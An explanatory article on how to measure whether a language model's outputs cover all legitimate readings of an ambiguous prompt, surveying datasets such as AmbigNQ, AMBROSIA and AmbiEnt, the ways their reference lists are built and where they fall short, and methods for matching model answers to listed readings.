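# Metrics for whether a language model covers all legitimate readings of a prompt

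## What counts as a different reading of a prompt

A *reading* is one way of understanding what a prompt asks. It is *legitimate* if a competent person could reasonably hold it, given the prompt and its context. Many prompts have more than one legitimate reading, and a model often answers under one without mentioning the others. Coverage metrics measure how many of these readings the model's output addresses.

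Prompts with more than one reading are common. In *AMBIGQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test data had several. Models can also produce one reading far more often than another. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) tested Llama 3 70B on database questions in which a phrase could modify either one noun or two. When the model produced a correct query, it matched the two-noun reading more than 97% of the time.

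Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one meaning when several are legitimate. They accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. They worry that a model repeats the same choice for a huge number of users, in confident prose, without the procedures that let people contest a court's or an agency's choice of meaning.

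### Reading, answer and wording

Two responses to one prompt can follow different readings, give different answers under the same reading, or give the same answer in different words. Only a new reading adds to coverage, but many automatic measures of variety also rise when only the answer or the wording changes.

Take the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", an example from Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. A model that translates the request into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has to choose between two conditions:

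```
(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20
genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so without the brackets the budget restricts only the thrillers. Suppose the database holds two horror films, which cost 20 million and 5 million, and two thrillers, which cost 20 million and 60 million. The condition with brackets returns two films. The one without brackets returns three, because it also includes the 5 million horror film.

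The prompt "List a capital city in Africa", from *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), has one reading and several dozen correct answers. It differs from the film request in what the asker would accept. Someone who meant the budget to cover both genres would call the three-film list wrong, whereas someone who asked for an African capital would accept Cairo even if they had thought of Nairobi first.

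Responses can be worded differently and still give the same answer. Zhang and colleagues show five differently worded responses from GPT-4o to "What's the best car to get in 2023?", all of which recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Two SQL queries can also look different and return the same rows. Saparina and Lapata therefore compare results in *AMBROSIA*: two queries count as different only if they return different results, and a question is ambiguous if it supports at least two such queries on the given database. This makes ambiguity depend on the data. If every horror film in the database had cost 20 million, both readings of the film request would return the same list, and the scoring would treat them as the same. Saparina and Lapata checked that the queries for their test questions returned distinct, non-empty results.

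Different results alone are not enough, since the African prompt has those too. Saparina and Lapata (2025) define an ambiguous question as one with distinct readings that lead to different answers. Statements have no answers to compare, so in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) look at what follows from the sentence. "John and Anna are married" has two readings because only one (married to each other) contradicts the claim that they are not a couple. A finer criterion soon produces too many readings to manage. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of parsed sentences that counted every possible scope of words like "every" and "some". It found that 5% of the sentences had at least 650,000 meanings each.

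A different reading is sometimes hard to distinguish from a different answer. Zhang and colleagues class the car question as subjective, with many valid answers. But one of the eight people who answered it for them chose a Mazda CX5 as "the best value per dollar", taking "best" to mean best value. Another person might take it to mean safest, or most fun to drive. An evaluator could count these as several readings or as one reading with many answers, depending on how finely they divide "best", and that choice will affect the score.

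### Where several readings come from

The table gives one example for each main source. The last row adapts a case that Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention, in which an employer asks a model to pick the most "qualified" candidate. The readings listed for it are illustrative.

| Source | Prompt | Readings | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" | The American football player Clay Matthews Jr. (69.5) or Clay Matthews III (91.5) | Min and colleagues |
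| Scope | "What activities does each gym offer?" | Activities common to all the gyms, or a separate list for each | Saparina and Lapata, *AMBROSIA* |
| Attachment | "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" | Budget applies to both genres, or to thrillers only | Saparina and Lapata, *Reasoning about Intent* |
| Time | "When does the new Family Guy season come out?" | Season 14, 15 or 16, depending on when the person asks | Min and colleagues |
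| Granularity | "Who issued CD Special?" | The bank, the branch, or both | Saparina and Lapata, *AMBROSIA* |
| Contested concept | "Which applicant is most qualified?" | Best credentials, longest experience, or best expected performance | Gur-Arieh and colleagues |

The mix of ambiguity types varies widely with the material. Of 100 questions that Min and colleagues sampled, 39% had unclear references to events and 23% had unclear references to people or things, with some questions in several categories. Their categories do not include scope. Liu and colleagues, who worked with pairs of statements, put 44.8% of their ambiguous examples under pragmatics, the gap between what a sentence literally means and what a speaker conveys by it. A coverage score from one of these collections is weak evidence of how well a model covers readings that arise from types of ambiguity the collection lacks.

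Some readings become apparent only from facts outside the prompt. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" has two possible answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Min and colleagues use a question of this kind to show that ambiguity depends on the evidence as well as the words. Context can also remove readings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues exclude from their account terms that have several senses when only one is clearly correct in context.

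Researchers disagree about how to apply labels such as "ambiguity" and "vagueness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity notes that theorists often distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, underspecification and context dependence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call "harmful" ambiguous because it may mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and "tall" vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. Saparina and Lapata classify the bank-or-branch question as "vagueness", but *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) separates questions of granularity from vagueness because the possible levels are definite.

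Measurement depends on whether the readings are discrete enough to list. Readings such as a bank and a branch can be listed, but the possible meanings of "recent" have no clear boundaries between them. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) groups "recent" with "large" as a word that sets no explicit threshold. An evaluator who lists three readings of "recent papers" (the past year, two years or five years) could just as well have listed six.

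### How a model produces responses

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same prompt can produce different responses. An early token may determine which reading the response follows. In the film query, for example, an opening bracket before the first genre makes it almost certain that the budget applies to both genres.

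Temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 98.8% and 1.2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. At a temperature close to zero, the model picks the most likely token every time. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude the least likely tokens. All of these settings act on tokens, so a higher temperature may produce a second reading of the prompt or only a synonym.

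An evaluator who wants several responses can get them in two main ways, which Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, set out formally. In independent sampling (their "parallel sampling") the model receives the same prompt $x$ each time and no response can draw on the others:

$$y^{(i)} \sim p(\cdot \mid x), \quad i = 1, \dots, n$$

In listing (their "enumeration") the prompt asks for several responses at once, and the model writes each one with the earlier ones already in view:

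$$y^{(k)} \sim p(\cdot \mid x', y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(k-1)})$$

Here $x'$ is the prompt with the added request. Troshin and colleagues also describe an intermediate method, in which the evaluator calls the model repeatedly and includes the earlier responses in each new prompt. The methods can give different results because, under independent sampling, the tenth response is exactly as likely as the first to follow the model's most likely reading. Under listing, when the model writes the second item, the text already contains that reading and an instruction to produce something else.

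### Three senses of preserving a reading

Saying that a model "preserves" a reading can mean that the reading appears in samples, that the model lists it on request, or that the model follows it once the user specifies it. An evaluator tests the first by sampling independent responses to the unaltered prompt and checking which readings they follow. The evaluator tests the second by asking for all the readings in one response and comparing them with a prepared list. The evaluator tests the third by rewriting the prompt to specify one reading, such as "Show all horror films, and thrillers with a 20M budget", and checking that the answer fits it.

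A model can often write the correct query for a reading that it fails to list on its own. Saparina and Lapata asked GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, to list up to five readings of each AMBROSIA question and write a query for each. Its queries covered 50.3% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions, compared with 82.2% for questions that already spelled out a single reading. The second figure is also a rough ceiling on the first, because the model would still have had some trouble with SQL even if it had thought of every reading.

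Older results by Liu and colleagues show a sharper split between the meanings a model can write out and those its probabilities allow for. They asked models to write out the separate meanings of ambiguous sentences, and human judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts and none by FLAN-T5, a smaller model. In another test, they generated 100 continuations for each meaning and measured how much less likely each one became when it followed the ambiguous sentence rather than the clear meaning. They made the same comparison for a decoy sentence with one noun swapped. For FLAN-T5, the drop in likelihood was smaller for the true meanings than for the decoy in 81.0% of cases, against 32.8% by chance. GPT-4 could not take this test because its interface did not expose the necessary probabilities.

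Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) draw a parallel distinction for values and opinions in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which corresponds to listing. A "steerably pluralistic" model adopts a perspective when someone specifies it. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as some reference population does, which is stricter than requiring each answer to appear in samples. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) similarly separates output coverage, steerability and distributional match, and reports that training a raw model into an assistant can harm all three.

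Which sense matters depends on the user. Someone who has not noticed the ambiguity will neither ask for a list of readings nor specify one, so success in those two senses does not help them. Sampling is also of limited help because most people see only one response. If a reading appears in one sample out of ten, about one user in ten receives it, and that user may not be the one who meant it.

### Two families of metric

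One family of metrics compares a model's output with a reference set, which lists the legitimate readings or the answers that go with them. These metrics are based on recall, the share of the list that the output covers, and precision, the share of the model's answers that match something on the list. The other family needs no list and measures how much the outputs differ from one another, for example by counting distinct words or measuring distances between numerical representations of the texts. NoveltyBench counts groups of responses that differ enough for a user to benefit from seeing more than one group.

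Ten responses that each name a different African capital would earn the highest possible count of distinct responses, even though they all follow one reading. NoveltyBench is designed for such cases, and Zhang and colleagues selected its real-user prompts partly for making "a single clearly interpretable request". Suppose a model gives three responses to the film request, one for each of the two readings and a third that ignores the budget. The faulty response may raise the count of distinct responses from two to three. Measured against the reference set, recall stays at 100% and precision falls to two thirds. These scores are reliable only if the reference set is complete, because a response that follows a legitimate reading missing from the set would lower precision just as the faulty one does.

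## How lists of legitimate readings are made

An evaluator can make a reference set by searching for the readings of questions that people have already asked, or by writing new questions whose readings are fixed in advance. Min and colleagues took the first approach with AmbigNQ, the dataset for their AmbigQA task. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) calls AmbigNQ the standard in ambiguity and clarification research and says its lists give "all possible answers" to each question. But Min and colleagues wrote that it is hard to know whether one has found every reading of a question.

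### Searching for every answer: AmbigNQ

Min and colleagues took their Google questions from NQ-Open, which pairs each question with an answer from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had assumed that each question had one answer, although annotators who answered the same test questions agreed only 49.2% of the time. In February and March 2020, Min and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to list the answers again in two stages.

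In the first stage, a worker receives a question and a search box limited to English Wikipedia. The worker reads as many pages as necessary and writes down every plausible answer. If there are several, the worker also rewrites the question once for each answer, changing as little as possible, so that only that answer fits. For "When was the city of new york founded?", one rewrite asks when the Dutch founded the city as New Amsterdam (1624), and the other asks when it came under English control and took its present name (1664). The rewrites record which reading of the question each date answers. A worker who finds two names for the same answer, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", enters them as one answer.

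In the second stage, a validator sees the lists that two first-stage workers wrote for the same question, along with the Wikipedia pages those workers opened. The validator marks each list as correct or incorrect, or combines the valid entries into a new list. Min and colleagues skipped this stage when the two lists matched exactly, which happened for 37% of questions.

Only the development and test questions went through both stages. Each training question had one worker and no validator. The table gives the percentage of questions with each number of answers.

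| Part of AmbigNQ | Questions | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development | 2,002 | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Test | 2,004 | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

The 14,042 questions have an average of 2.1 answers each. Only 47% of the training questions have several answers, a lower share than in the development and test sets. Min and colleagues think this is because a single worker misses more answers. The share also differs between the development and test sets, because NQ-Open's test set contains more questions for which annotators struggle to find an answer.

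First-stage workers could also skip a question if they found no answer, or if it was badly formed, too subjective or too ambiguous. Min and colleagues give "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?" as an example. AmbigNQ therefore leaves out some of the prompts with the most readings, and a high coverage score on it is no evidence that a model handles those prompts well.

### What the agreement figures say about missed readings

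Min and colleagues compared the two first-stage lists for the development questions and found an agreement of 60.8 F1. F1 combines precision and recall, and is 100 when two lists contain the same answers and 0 when they share none. If one worker lists a single answer and the other lists that answer plus one more, the score is 67, so average agreement was slightly lower than in this example.

For 39% of questions, the two workers' lists did not match exactly but the validator accepted both, perhaps because they differed only in wording. For another 24%, one worker had missed an answer that the other found, or had included an invalid one.

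A simple model gives a sense of how much two workers might miss between them. Suppose that every answer they list is valid, and that each worker independently finds any given reading with probability $p$. If a question has $n$ readings, each worker lists about $np$ of them and both list about $np^2$, so

$$\text{F1} \approx \frac{2np^2}{np + np} = p$$

An F1 of 60.8 would mean that each worker finds about 61% of the readings. Together they would miss about $(1 - 0.608)^2$, or 15%, so the merged list would contain about 85%. The true share could be higher, because some of the disagreement was about wording or invalid answers. It could be lower, because two workers are likely to miss the same obscure readings.

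Two of the authors then annotated a sample of 50 validations, and their answers agreed with the validators' at 89.0 F1. People evidently agree much more about whether a proposed answer is valid than about which answers to propose. But high agreement at this stage does not mean that the lists are complete. Validators start from the two existing lists and the pages behind them, so they can easily overlook a reading that both first-stage workers missed, and so can a second person reviewing the same material. Validators could run their own searches, but they earned $0.15 per question, compared with $0.75 in the first stage, which suggests that Min and colleagues expected them to spend much less time.

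The original NQ-Open answers provide a partial external check on the AmbigNQ lists. For 29.4% of the development questions, the AmbigNQ list does not include the NQ-Open answer. Min and colleagues examined 50 of these cases and judged AmbigNQ to be correct in 92%. The most common cause of the mismatch was that the two datasets worded the answer differently. In the other 8%, the AmbigNQ list was incomplete. For a question about the year computers first used chips, for example, the list includes 1962, the date for a prototype, but omits 1974, the date for a production machine.

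Eight percent of 29.4% is about 2% of all development questions. This is a minimum, because NQ-Open usually has only one answer to compare against, and a list that includes that answer may still lack others.

### Building the readings in: AMBROSIA

Saparina and Lapata avoided the search problem by building AMBROSIA's databases around readings they had chosen in advance. They could not use existing databases because most of those in standard SQL tests allow only one sensible reading of a question. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean the activities common to all gyms only if the gyms in the database share at least one. Other researchers had created ambiguity by adding duplicate tables, such as "Scriptwriters" beside "Screenwriters", but a well-designed database would not contain both.

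Saparina and Lapata started with 16 subject areas, such as banking and hospitality. For each type of ambiguity, they wrote a template for the structure the data must have. For the gym question, each gym offers several classes, each class may run at several gyms, and one class (yoga) runs at all of them. Saparina and Lapata used OpenChat, a small language model, to generate concepts to fill the templates, and kept 881 of the 1,883. They then used the same model to write the commands that create the tables and fill them with a few rows. After removing commands that failed and databases that looked unnatural, they had 846 databases with about five tables each.

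For scope and attachment ambiguities, a program generated two SQL queries per question from templates, along with a clumsy version of the question, such as "What Name of Classes do we have for every Gyms?" Twenty annotators rewrote these questions in natural English and wrote out each reading as a separate, unambiguous question.

AMBROSIA used a different method for questions about granularity, which it classes as vague. Saparina and Lapata temporarily merged specific tables, such as "Bank" and "Branch", into a general one called "Banking Institution". Ten annotators with SQL experience wrote questions and queries for the simplified database. Saparina and Lapata then restored the original tables and made separate queries for the bank, the branch or both.

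The finished dataset has 501 questions with scope ambiguity, 362 with attachment ambiguity and 414 that are vague. Scope and attachment questions have exactly two listed readings each, and vague questions have two or three.

These lists are complete only for the ambiguity their designers built in. A scope question has two listed readings because its template has two queries, even if its wording allows a third. Saparina and Lapata exclude words with several senses, such as "Mississippi" (the river or the state), and do not count uncertainty about which columns to show. They also acknowledge that some readings their annotators wrote may be unclear or fail to resolve the ambiguity.

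*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) uses a similar method for systems that search a collection of documents before answering. Annotators received a type of entity, such as parks, with examples from the collection. They had to write questions that could refer to any of the examples without naming one, such as "What are the park's opening hours?" The entities in the collection then serve as the readings, so an evaluator does not have to guess what an asker might have meant.

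### Defining readings by what follows from them: AmbiEnt

Liu and colleagues built the AmbiEnt dataset around their test of what follows from a sentence. Each example pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither, which they label "neutral". An example is ambiguous if different readings lead to different labels, and its list of readings has one rewrite for each of those labels.

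One premise in AmbiEnt is "It is currently March, and they plan to schedule their wedding for next December." The hypothesis puts the wedding in the following year. The premise entails the hypothesis if "next December" means December of next year, but contradicts it if the phrase means the coming December. If the hypothesis were instead that the wedding will take place in winter, both readings would lead to the same label, and AmbiEnt would treat the example as unambiguous. Defining ambiguity by its effect on the label keeps the lists of readings short, but they don't include every meaning of the premise.

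Liu and colleagues wrote or collected 142 of the examples. To get more, they searched an existing dataset for pairs on which two annotators had disagreed. They gave these pairs and similar ones to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, and asked for new pairs with the same pattern. A classifier then kept the new pairs for which at least two labels seemed possible. This filter can bias the collection, because it removes ambiguous pairs that the classifier does not recognise as ambiguous.

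Thirty-seven university linguistics students annotated 2,616 of the generated pairs, two working independently on each, and could discard poor examples. One author then merged the two annotations, resolving disagreements, and could add readings that both students had missed. This left 1,503 examples. The handwritten and collected examples brought the total to 1,645, of which 35.2% are ambiguous.

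To check the merging, Liu and colleagues had four of their paper's authors label the same 50 examples. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neutral, so even experts who had designed the task often disagreed about whether a neutral reading belonged on the list.

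Liu and colleagues asked nine crowdworkers to review each ambiguous example. When the workers had to pick a single label, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.12. When they labelled the rewrites instead, it rose to 0.67. Much of the disagreement therefore came from workers following different readings. The workers accepted 96.7% of the listed readings as possible meanings. For 89.7% of the examples, a majority accepted every listed reading and confirmed its label.

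However, the workers also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which Liu and colleagues made by translating each sentence into Yorùbá and back. Many decoys were close paraphrases, so accepting them was not always a mistake, but the high acceptance rate still makes the 96.7% less impressive. Like the validators of AmbigNQ, these workers judged readings that someone else had proposed, so their approval is weak evidence that no readings were missing.

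### Readings that depend on a passage: Abg-CoQA

*Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses conversations in which people ask questions about a short text. One text is a news report about a teenage suspect whom the Dallas police had named but CNN had not. The answer to "Was he identified by name?" is "yes" if the question is about the police and "no" if it is about CNN. Without the report, a reader would have no reason to distinguish these readings.

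Most questions in the original conversations were clear, so Guo and colleagues made ambiguity more likely by showing annotators the passage but only one or two of the earlier exchanges. Guo and colleagues also selected questions that a model answered correctly with the full conversation but much less accurately with the shortened one. Some readings in the dataset therefore exist only because the annotators could not see what the people in the conversation had already established.

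For each ambiguous question, an annotator wrote a clarifying question, all the possible replies, and the answer that each reply would lead to. The dataset has 8,615 questions about 3,968 passages, and 994 of the questions (11.5%) are ambiguous. Of these, 74% have two possible replies and 15% have more than two.

The other 11% have only one reply. Guo and colleagues explain that the annotators who wrote these mostly wanted to confirm a reading they already thought very likely. But a question with only one possible reading is not ambiguous, so these lists must be incomplete. An evaluator should extend them or leave them out.

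Guo and colleagues also had two workers judge whether each of 68 questions was ambiguous. Agreement between the workers was a kappa of 0.26, well below the figures for AmbiEnt. Different workers might have given a second reading to many of the 7,621 questions labeled "unambiguous".

### Re-annotating from fixed evidence: CondAmbigQA

*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) made new lists for 2,000 questions from AmbigNQ. Each entry contains a condition, the answer correct under it, and citations to Wikipedia passages. For example, "When did the US leave the gold standard?" has three answers: 1933, when the government ended domestic convertibility; 1968, when it removed the gold reserve requirement for its currency; and 1971, when it ended international convertibility.

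Li and colleagues explain why they changed the method in an earlier version of the dataset, which has 200 questions. They consider it infeasible to list every interpretation. They also criticise earlier datasets for not publishing the version of Wikipedia that annotators used, since answers become outdated as pages change. They therefore retrieved the 20 most relevant passages for each question, stored them with the data and looked for readings only there. Such a list is meant to cover only the main readings in those passages, and another person can check it by reading the same text. It will still lack any reading that the retrieval system failed to find.

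For the larger version, GPT-4o first removed questions whose readings did not lead to meaningfully different answers. It then drafted the conditions and answers, which four doctoral students and two research assistants reviewed. The first drafts were satisfactory in 40% of cases, and two more rounds of feedback raised this to 85%. Li and colleagues report that the whole dataset took about 150 hours of work. They estimate that a person working without a model would need at least 30 minutes per question.

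Drafting the reference set with GPT-4o is fast, but it makes the comparison less fair when GPT-4o is also one of the models under test. Li and colleagues asked eight models to find the conditions for each question, and a judge model scored their answers against the reference set from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.552 and the next best model scored 0.302. GPT-4o may be better at the task, but it also has an advantage because the reference set began as its own drafts.

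The new lists are not especially long either. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave 1.74 answers on average, 0.17 fewer than expected, which implies that the reference lists average about 1.9. Since that average is below two, some questions that passed the ambiguity filter must have only one listed reading.

### Who decides, and how the date matters

None of these procedures involves asking the person who wrote the original question what they meant. The table lists who decides instead and what limits the readings they can accept.

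| Dataset | Who decides which readings are legitimate | What limits the list |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | Two crowdworkers and a validator | What they find on English Wikipedia |
| AMBROSIA | The designers, through templates, and annotators | The contents of the database |
| AmbiEnt | Two linguistics students and an author | The effect on one paired sentence |
| Abg-CoQA | A crowdworker | The passage and one or two earlier exchanges |
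| CondAmbigQA | GPT-4o and human reviewers | The retrieved passages |

The lists also treat every reading as equally important. Min and colleagues examined 15 questions for which their model gave only one of several listed answers. In 11 cases, they found it hard to argue for one answer over the rest, but in the other four, the model's answer was arguably the most likely one. For instance, a question about who "did" a song could refer to its famous performer or its little-known songwriter. A model that omits the songwriter loses as much recall as one that omits the performer, even though far fewer users would notice.

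Whether a reading is legitimate also depends on the date. For questions such as the one about the new Family Guy season, Min and colleagues told workers to list at most the three most recent events before 1 January 2018. Without such a rule, the list would include every season of the show. But a model that answers in 2026 with the date of the latest season will be marked wrong, even though that is the most natural reading of the question.

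An answer that was correct until recently can count as an error. One question asked how many times a cricket team had reached the final of the Indian Premier League, and the reference answer was eight. A model answered "eight, seven" and lost precision for the seven. Min and colleagues point out that the team did not reach its eighth final until 2019, so seven had been correct shortly before they collected the data.

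### What an incomplete list does to the scores

Suppose a city has four parks, and a user asks for "the park's" opening hours. All four readings are legitimate, but the reference set lists only North Park and South Park. A model gives the correct hours for North, South and East Park. It covers both listed readings, so its measured recall is $2/2 = 1.0$, but its true recall is $3/4 = 0.75$. Its measured precision is $2/3 \approx 0.67$ because the list omits East Park, although its true precision is 1.0 because all three answers are right.

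The table compares this model with two others. Every answer from all three models is correct.

| Parks in the response | Measured recall | True recall | Measured precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, South | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| North, South, East | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| North, East, West | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

The first model gets perfect scores and ranks above the second, which covers more readings. The third covers as many readings as the second but has half its measured recall, because it happened to name the two parks missing from the list. Missing entries can therefore raise or lower measured recall, but they can only lower measured precision. Recall is probably overestimated more often than underestimated, because the readings that annotators miss tend to be obscure, and a model is likely to miss them too.

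A model trained on an incomplete list can also learn to omit the missing readings. Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to list readings, rewarding recall when a question had several reference answers and precision when it had only one. If annotators overlook the second reading of a question, this training penalises the model for finding it.

Incomplete lists could partly explain why the results of that training differ between datasets. On questions with a single reference answer, the trained model's precision was 74.7% on AMBROSIA but 40.7% on Abg-CoQA. Saparina and Lapata attribute the low figure to the model's tendency to produce extra readings. However, AMBROSIA's unambiguous questions are rewrites that spell out one reading, whereas Abg-CoQA's are questions in which an annotator noticed no ambiguity. Two workers agreed poorly on that judgement, so some of the extra readings may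 be legitimate. An evaluator could check by showing several people the passage and a sample of the unmatched answers, and asking whether each answer responds to a reasonable reading of the question.

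## Matching a model's output to the listed readings

Once an evaluator has a reference set, they must decide which of its entries a response expresses. They first separate the response into individual answers, then compare each answer with each entry. Separating the answers is easy when the model numbers them or writes separate database queries, but much harder when it replies in several paragraphs of prose. The comparison can miss readings the model covered if the matcher is too strict, or credit readings the model didn't cover if it is too lenient.

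### Comparing words

The simplest matcher checks whether two strings are identical. A standard version on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, first lowercases both strings and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". "The Holy Roman Empire" then matches "holy roman empire", but "Poland" does not match "the early Polish state".

Evaluators can reduce such misses by listing several names for each answer. *What's in a Name?* (2021) took extra names from Freebase, a large database of facts, and accepted a prediction that matched any of them. For "Sun Life Stadium", the added names include "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Dolphins Stadium". Matching any listed name works well when a question has one reading, but it can merge readings that refer to different times. If a user asks what the stadium is called, each name may be the right answer for a different year.

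No list of names includes every paraphrase. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) examined 50 questions for which people accepted an answer that string matching rejected. Of the answers people rated "definitely correct", 60% restated the reference answer in different words.

Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit instead. After the same clean-up, the Hugging Face code counts the words that two answers share:

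$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

Saparina and Lapata show how this fails with a passage from Abg-CoQA that names Greater Moravia, Bohemia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire as states that ruled Silesia. After a question about Bohemia, the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" If the reference answer is "the early Polish state" and a model answers "Poland", the two answers share no words and the score is 0. "The Bohemian state" is wrong because the user asked for a state other than Bohemia, but it shares the word "state" with the reference, so it scores $2 \times 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4$.

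Partial scores are also hard to interpret. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) compared F1 with human judgments and found that people judged almost every answer scoring above 0 to be equivalent to the reference. An answer that scores 0.3 is therefore not half as correct as one that scores 0.6. F1 underestimated the models' performance overall, though less so when each question had more reference answers.

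### Comparing query results

For database questions, an evaluator can avoid the problem of wording by comparing query results, as in AMBROSIA. Saparina and Lapata score a query 1 if its results equal those of the reference query and 0 otherwise.

A query can fail this test even though it follows a listed reading. Saparina and Lapata found that their model sometimes added ID columns that were not in the question. They had instructed the model to return only the requested columns, so this was an error, but not a misreading of the question. Some other queries did not run.

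A query can also pass by coincidence. On the four-film database from the horror and thriller example, a query for films of any genre with a budget of 20 million would return the same two films as the reading in which the budget applies to both genres. Running the queries on a second database that also contains comedies would expose the mistake.

### Comparing meanings

An entailment model takes two statements and predicts whether the first implies the second. An evaluator can count a reading as covered if the response implies the corresponding reference answer. This handles paraphrases better than word overlap, but it can produce too many matches because a response can imply a reference answer while saying more than it does. If a model answers "Who issued CD Special?" by saying that the bank and the branch both did, the answer implies all three reference answers: the bank, the branch, and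 both.

*Tomayto, Tomahto* uses a similar one-way standard for human judgments, under which an answer is acceptable if it is equivalent to the reference or improves on it. This is sensible when a question has one right answer, but risky when it is unclear how specific the answer should be. For example, an Abg-CoQA question about what some pupils were reading could be asking for a type of book or a particular one. The title of a novel might seem to improve on the answer "novels", but it answers the other reading of the question.

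The other option is to ask a language model whether two answers match. Saparina and Lapata used Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open model, as the judge for Abg-CoQA. They adapted its prompt from earlier work that reported 98% agreement between human and automatic judgments. That figure comes from a different test, so it is only indirect evidence that the judge works well on Abg-CoQA. They also compared the judge with a much larger Qwen3 model on several sets of answers and found an average difference in accuracy of 1.4%. When the two disagreed, the small judge was usually stricter, tending to reject less obvious rewordings.

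*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) uses a judge prompt, written for short factual questions, that counts a response as incorrect if it "gives several possible answers for the same target without choosing one". This rule stops a model from getting credit by guessing repeatedly. But if an evaluator applied the prompt to a whole response to an ambiguous question, a model that set out every legitimate reading could fail, while one that silently chose a single reading would pass. To measure coverage, the evaluator should have the judge compare one answer with one reference entry at a time.

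### Finding readings in a long response

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways to work out which points from a set of source texts a long response covers:

- **Entailment.** A language model breaks the response and the sources into short statements, rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, and drops source statements that are irrelevant to the user's question. It then checks pairs of statements. A source statement is covered if a statement in the response implies it, directly or through a chain of other statements.
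- **Questions and answers.** A model writes questions about the content of all the texts, answers them separately from the response and from each source, and compares the answers to each question.
- **End to end.** A model receives the user's question, the sources and the response together, and lists the points that are covered and missing.

The entailment method takes a lot of computation. With $r$ statements from the response and $s$ from the sources, it needs $2rs + s(s-1)$ comparisons, or 780 for a response with 10 statements and sources with 20.

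Dejl and colleagues tested the methods on responses whose coverage they already knew. They used 1,200 responses to questions on which two Wikipedia passages disagree, with human labels showing whether each response reflected neither passage, one or both. They also used 500 items from a dataset of artificial conflicts, in which each response supports one known side. These are conflicts between sources rather than different readings of a question, but the matching task is similar because the evaluator has to tell whether a response includes both answers or only one.

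The entailment method did worst on both datasets, probably because it compares isolated statements without the surrounding text. The best end-to-end version's scores were consistent with the labels at a rate of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best question-and-answer version. However, the end-to-end results varied more across the five judging models, with a standard deviation of 0.044, compared with 0.009 for the question-and-answer method. Irrelevant material in longer sources also interfered more with the end-to-end method.

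Dejl and colleagues then used the best version of each of these two methods to score five models on 500 questions from Reddit. Both methods ranked gpt-oss-120b first and Qwen 2.5 72B last. But gpt-oss-120b covered 83% of the relevant points according to the end-to-end method and 71% according to the question-and-answer method, probably because the question-and-answer method divides the sources into more, smaller points. So coverage figures from different matchers can't be compared, even when the matchers rank the models in the same order.

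### AmbigQA's correctness score

AmbigQA asks a model for pairs, each with an answer and a rewritten question that the answer fits. Min and colleagues score both parts. If the model's $i$-th pair has the question $x_i$ and the answer $y_i$, its correctness score is

$$c_i = \max_{j \,:\, y_i \in A_j} f(x_i, q_j)$$

$q_j$ is the $j$-th reference question, $A_j$ is the set of accepted names for its answer, and $f$ measures the similarity of two questions on a scale from 0 to 1. The score $c_i$ for the model's $i$-th question-answer pair is the highest similarity between the model's question and any reference question whose answer the model gave. If the model's answer is in none of the sets, the score is 0. For $m$ predicted pairs and $n$ reference pairs, precision is $\sum_i c_i / m$ and recall is $\sum_i c_i / n$. To score the answers alone, an evaluator sets $f$ to 1.

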